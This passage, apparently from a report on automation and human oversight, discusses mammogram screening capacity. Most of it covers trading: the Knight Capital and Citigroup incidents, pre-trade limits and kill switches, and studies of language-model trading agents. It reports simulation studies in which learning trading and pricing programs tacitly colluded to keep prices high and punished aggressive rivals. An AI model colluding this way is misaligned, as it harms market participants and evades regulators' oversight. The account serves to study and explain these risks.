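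The value of the hours saved on mammograms also depends on how the programme uses them. When it clears the images tagged as normal, it needs 1,610 reading hours per 100,000 women and saves 1,230. The saved hours would be enough to screen another 76,000 women. At about six cancers per 1,000 women, that could mean finding more than 400 cancers, compared with the ten that clearing images would miss.

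Some programmes could use that capacity. Eisemann and colleagues note that guidelines now recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies as well, although radiologists are already scarce. Cancer is less common among women in their forties, so screening them would find fewer cancers, some of them harmless. The calculation also assumes that reading time is what limits the programme. If women are waiting for a mammography machine or a biopsy appointment, clearing images automatically won't get them seen sooner, and the programme would miss the ten cancers without finding others.

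## Financial trading

Trading software can send thousands of orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. Since long before language models existed, banks and brokers have let software trade within limits that people set beforehand, while keeping the power to stop it.

Trading involves several tasks, and an error looks different in each:

- Execution. Somebody has already decided to sell a million shares. Software splits the sale into small orders and chooses when to send each one and at what price.
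- Strategy. Somebody has to decide what to buy and sell, and how much to risk on it.
- Managing a client's money. Somebody has to decide which risks suit a particular person, who may need the money for a house next year.

Execution errors are often easy to identify because software can compare the shares it sold with the instruction it received. Strategy is harder to judge because a trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether the decision was sensible or reckless. Even a profitable investment of a client's money may have been a mistake if the client couldn't have afforded a loss.

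Trades are also hard to undo. A firm that buys shares by mistake can resell them, but only at whatever price buyers will then pay.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a mistake in installing software.

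In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new code reused a setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted filled shares and never retested the rest of the function. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading after they had been filled and turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades.

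Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits for each account and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

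The average loss gives an idea of what a faster stop was worth:

*loss per minute = $460 million / 45 ≈ $10.2 million*

*loss if Knight had stopped after five minutes ≈ $51 million*

*saving ≈ $409 million*

This assumes the losses built up evenly, which they probably didn't. If they came more slowly before the engineers' attempted fix, stopping after five minutes would have saved more. Assuming even losses, an automatic stop after ten seconds would have cut the total to about $1.7 million, and no person could have diagnosed the fault that quickly.

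People could have helped most before trading began. According to the SEC, having a second person check the installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under its rule on market access. By then Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm. (An average cost per order is a poor guide to losses of this size, as with the shop's riskiest bulk orders.)

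### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A person made the error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, and software stopped most of it, whereas at Knight people failed to stop faulty software. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives a minute-by-minute account of the Citigroup error.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million worth of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the total showed −58,000,000, which looked about right.

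A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the ones that could be overridden with a single click. Another box gave the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by blocks the trader couldn't override | $248 billion |
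| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automated controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was set to spread the sale over the day, which limited how much it sold in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times what the trader had intended and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

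The trader's approval was almost useless as a check, but the same trader was the first person to notice the mistake, after seeing an unexpected position in a separate risk system. That system helped because it showed the same trade without repeating the original error. The team responsible for monitoring that morning was covering for absent colleagues. It didn't escalate the 284 alerts about oversized orders, and was calling other desks to find out why the market had fallen.

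Automated limits also depend on the people who set them. Citigroup had limited the total value of a basket of shares on its New York desk since 2013, but had not extended the limit to London. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. A temporary change like this should have an expiry date.

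Even a good limit leaves room for expensive mistakes. After the accident, Citigroup set a $4 billion limit on baskets for London, which would have stopped the whole $444 billion order. But an order for 50 times the intended sale would have been $2.9 billion, which is below the limit.

### Controls that work at the speed of trading

Firms therefore use several controls, each of which can stop an order that got past the others:

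1. Pre-trade limits. Before an order leaves the firm, software rejects it if it is too large or looks like a duplicate. Knight had such checks earlier in its system but nothing adequate at the last step, where a comparison of the orders going in with the orders coming out would have exposed the fault.
2. Price bands. Software rejects or suspends orders too far from the current market price. Knight had a band of 9.5%, but it didn't apply to orders that customers had sent before the market opened, which included the 212 that caused the trouble.
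3. Position caps. Software blocks new orders once the firm's total holdings reach a set amount. The Knight account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight ended the episode with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these built up evenly, a working cap would have stopped the trading in about a second.
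4. Kill switches. A person or a program cancels all outstanding orders and prevents new ones. Somebody must have the authority to use the switch before knowing the cause, because Knight kept trading while its engineers looked for the fault. A kill switch doesn't get rid of shares the firm has already bought.
5. Market-wide halts. Exchanges stop trading for everyone. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during the day usually halts trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening.

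The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the market to use controls that block erroneous orders and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. In its initial review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't examine what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned.

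The EU has similar requirements, including pre-trade limits, real-time monitoring and a kill switch. They are set out in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and RTS 6, a technical standard under that law. MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading, which the FCA cites, covers trading in which software decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with "limited or no human intervention". Trading by a language model that made these decisions would seem to qualify. Neither the American nor the European rules require a person to approve every order.

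On the five-level scale, execution can run at full automation within hard limits, or at the veto level if someone who can stop it is watching. Knight's senior staff were watching, but they had no automatic cap or clear procedure for disconnecting the system, so their veto didn't work.

### How language-model agents have traded

Limits can stop an order that is thousands of times too large, but they can't prevent a bad trade of normal size. Language-model agents now also decide which trades to make, and their results so far are poor.

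In the Alpha Arena contest, the AI lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, but the other four lost heavily. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* puts GPT-5's final balance at $4,126, while Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports a loss that would leave $3,733. By either account, the six together lost between 28% and 30% of their money. Nof1 blamed trading costs for much of the losses in early runs, because the models traded too often for small gains.

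*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that used customers' money. For 21 days, the model Qwen3 traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value rests mostly on popularity, for 3,505 accounts. Of these accounts, 16.2% made a profit. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, so a coin's price had to rise by nearly 5% before buying and selling it broke even.

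The same company later ran agents in another crypto market, mostly with simulated money but real prices. In one four-day period, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human customers of the exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which might favour successful traders. But the simulation also made the agents' results look better, because it assumed that their orders never moved the price.

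*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on American shares in three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what anyone could have earned by taking the same general risks, such as holding the whole market. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%).

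A simple rule that follows price trends made 19.0% in the 2026 period, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. In 2020 the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, so they sold during the crash and missed much of the recovery. But Wang used small and mid-sized models, and stronger ones might do better.

| Test | Length | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
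| Alpha Arena | 17 days | 6 models, one account each | 2 models made money |
| DeepFund | 24 trading days | 9 models | 1 model made money, while the S&P 500 fell 6.9% |
| Memecoin accounts | 21 days | 3,505 accounts, one model | 16.2% of accounts made money |
| Wang's benchmark | Three periods of about a year | 6 models, 91 runs | No run had a significant alpha |

The DeepFund result comes from *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents.

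### Why a short contest can't separate skill from luck

Alpha Arena doesn't show that Qwen is good at trading or that GPT-5 is bad at it. If each of the six models had a 50% chance of making money, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least four lost money. The size of the losses mostly reflects how much risk the models took.

In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily have put them in the wrong order.

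The alpha from one run of about a year had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points. To stand out from luck, an agent's edge has to be about twice the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the time:

*years needed ≈ (2 × 7.2 / true edge in % a year)²*

An agent with a real edge of 3% a year, which many fund managers would envy, would need about 23 years to show that its results weren't luck. To show this in a contest of 24 trading days, an agent would need an edge of around 47% a year. Contests also draw attention to the winner, who may only have been lucky. Among 100 agents with no skill, about five will get results that an unskilled agent has only a 5% chance of matching.

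Researchers can get longer records by testing agents on past prices, but an agent's training data may already include what happened. When Wang asked one model how shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For dates after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25.

Small timing errors can also make a losing strategy look profitable. A rule that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. But many of those headlines had appeared after the market closed. When the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) reports that agents' rankings can also depend on how a test assumes their orders are filled.

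Longer tests have tended to shrink the advantages that earlier studies reported. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test covering 20 years and more than 100 shares in which those advantages largely disappeared. The survey also cites a study in which language models' readings of headlines predicted the next day's returns, which is some evidence of real skill. But the predictions got weaker as more people used such models, as one would expect if everybody trades on the same idea.

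### What supervision can do about bad trades

A person who approves each trade can check that it matches her instructions and isn't absurdly large, but it is much harder for her to catch a bad idea. In Wang's runs, half of the agents' decisions beat the market over the next five days, and the approver would have to know in advance which half. Planting trades with wrong amounts would measure how often she catches that kind of error. The same test wouldn't work for bad ideas, because a planted trade that was certain to lose money would look strange.

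Instructions can reduce risk, but they are weaker than limits. When Wang told one model to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, its average share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 points. Barton and colleagues found that agents typically borrowed to make their bets five times larger, however volatile prices were. The agents' developers required them to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close the position. The exchange closed 5.8% of the positions for which agents stated this figure, compared with 1.2% of those for which they didn't, probably because agents stated it when planning to take more risk.

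Barton and colleagues conclude that such limits should be built into the software that handles the orders. They also found that a setting that looks like a limit may not work as one. In the memecoin trial, a customer's trading frequency setting overrode her written strategy, but in the later system the strategy often overrode the setting.

#### Agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

In September 2026 the American broker Robinhood announced agents inside its app that can research investments and trade (Robinhood, 2026). An agent can use only the money in a separate account. By default the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off at any time. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

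By default, the agent works at the approval level. With approval off and a Loop running overnight, it is fully automated, because the customer is asleep and can't veto its orders. The separate account probably protects her better than approval does. If she puts $500 in it and the agent can't borrow, she can't lose more than $500, whether or not she reads the orders.

Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time, and that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had already opened accounts for an earlier service that let them do the same. Their agents use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, a figure that includes uses other than trades.

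It is unclear who would be liable if an agent lost a customer's savings. According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that taking an agent's suggestions is like taking them from a friend or the internet. A human adviser normally has to consider whether an investment suits the client. A customer could therefore hand her money to an agent that behaves like an adviser without getting that protection.

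### When many agents make the same trade

Each customer's limits apply only to their own account, so they can all work as intended while the wider market gets into trouble. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in the memecoin trial bought the same coin within an hour, and none of them needed to place a large order to do so.

If 5% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers had agents that each sold $1,000 of shares on the same bad news, they would together sell about $1.45 billion, slightly more than Citigroup sold by mistake. The effect would probably be smaller, because the American market is larger and Citigroup's error happened on a British holiday. But no pre-trade limit would catch these sales, because every order would be small and intentional.

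Agents can make the same choices for trivial reasons. In the later crypto trial, the software showed agents the three coins with the largest gains. Barton and colleagues estimate that this made agents 1.75 times as likely to choose a coin just inside the list as one just outside it. Changing what the software shows could therefore move money in thousands of accounts.

The memecoin trial is close to a worst case for herding, because all the agents used the same model in a tiny market. Customers of a large broker can choose different models and give them different instructions. Even in the trial, 93% of trades happened in five-minute periods that included both buyers and sellers. Human investors also copy one another. Still, the agents' portfolios became more alike over the 21 days, so early differences may not last.

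#### Learning to keep prices high

Agents could also harm a market by learning not to compete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple programs set prices in a simulated market and learn by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would, without communicating. They also learned to deter price cuts with temporary price wars. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

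Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar among simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Traders with private information earn more as a group if they all hold back, because aggressive trading reveals what they know. In some conditions, the simulated traders learned to punish those who traded too aggressively. In others, they permanently gave up aggressive trading after some unlucky losses, and this was just as profitable for the group.

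The second result is awkward for regulators because there is no agreement, or even a threat, for them to find. But both experiments used simple learning programs in artificial markets, and Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. The experiments show that collusion is possible without communication, but they don't show that agents in real markets are colluding.

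#### What central banks now say

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the British financial system, warned in 2024 that trading agents might collude in ways that are hard to detect, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But in October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

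In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech on AI agents in finance, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The Bank was also exploring kill switches for trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026).

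Hall repeated the warning about collusion in November and added that agents could make prices more volatile and reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

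A kill switch for a whole market would be harder to use than one for a single firm. Knight's faulty server did nothing useful, so switching it off could only help. But if agents did much of the buying as well as the selling, switching them all off during a fall would remove buyers when sellers most needed them. Stopping only the selling agents would leave their customers unable to sell shares that were losing value.

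Brokers could test in advance whether many of their customers' agents would sell at once. A broker could copy a few thousand of these agents, with their real instructions, into a simulated market, give them all the same invented bad news, and count how many sell within the first minute. If most of them do, the broker could make them act at different times or limit how much they sell in total. Several brokers would have to share their results, though, because agents at different firms may run on the same model.
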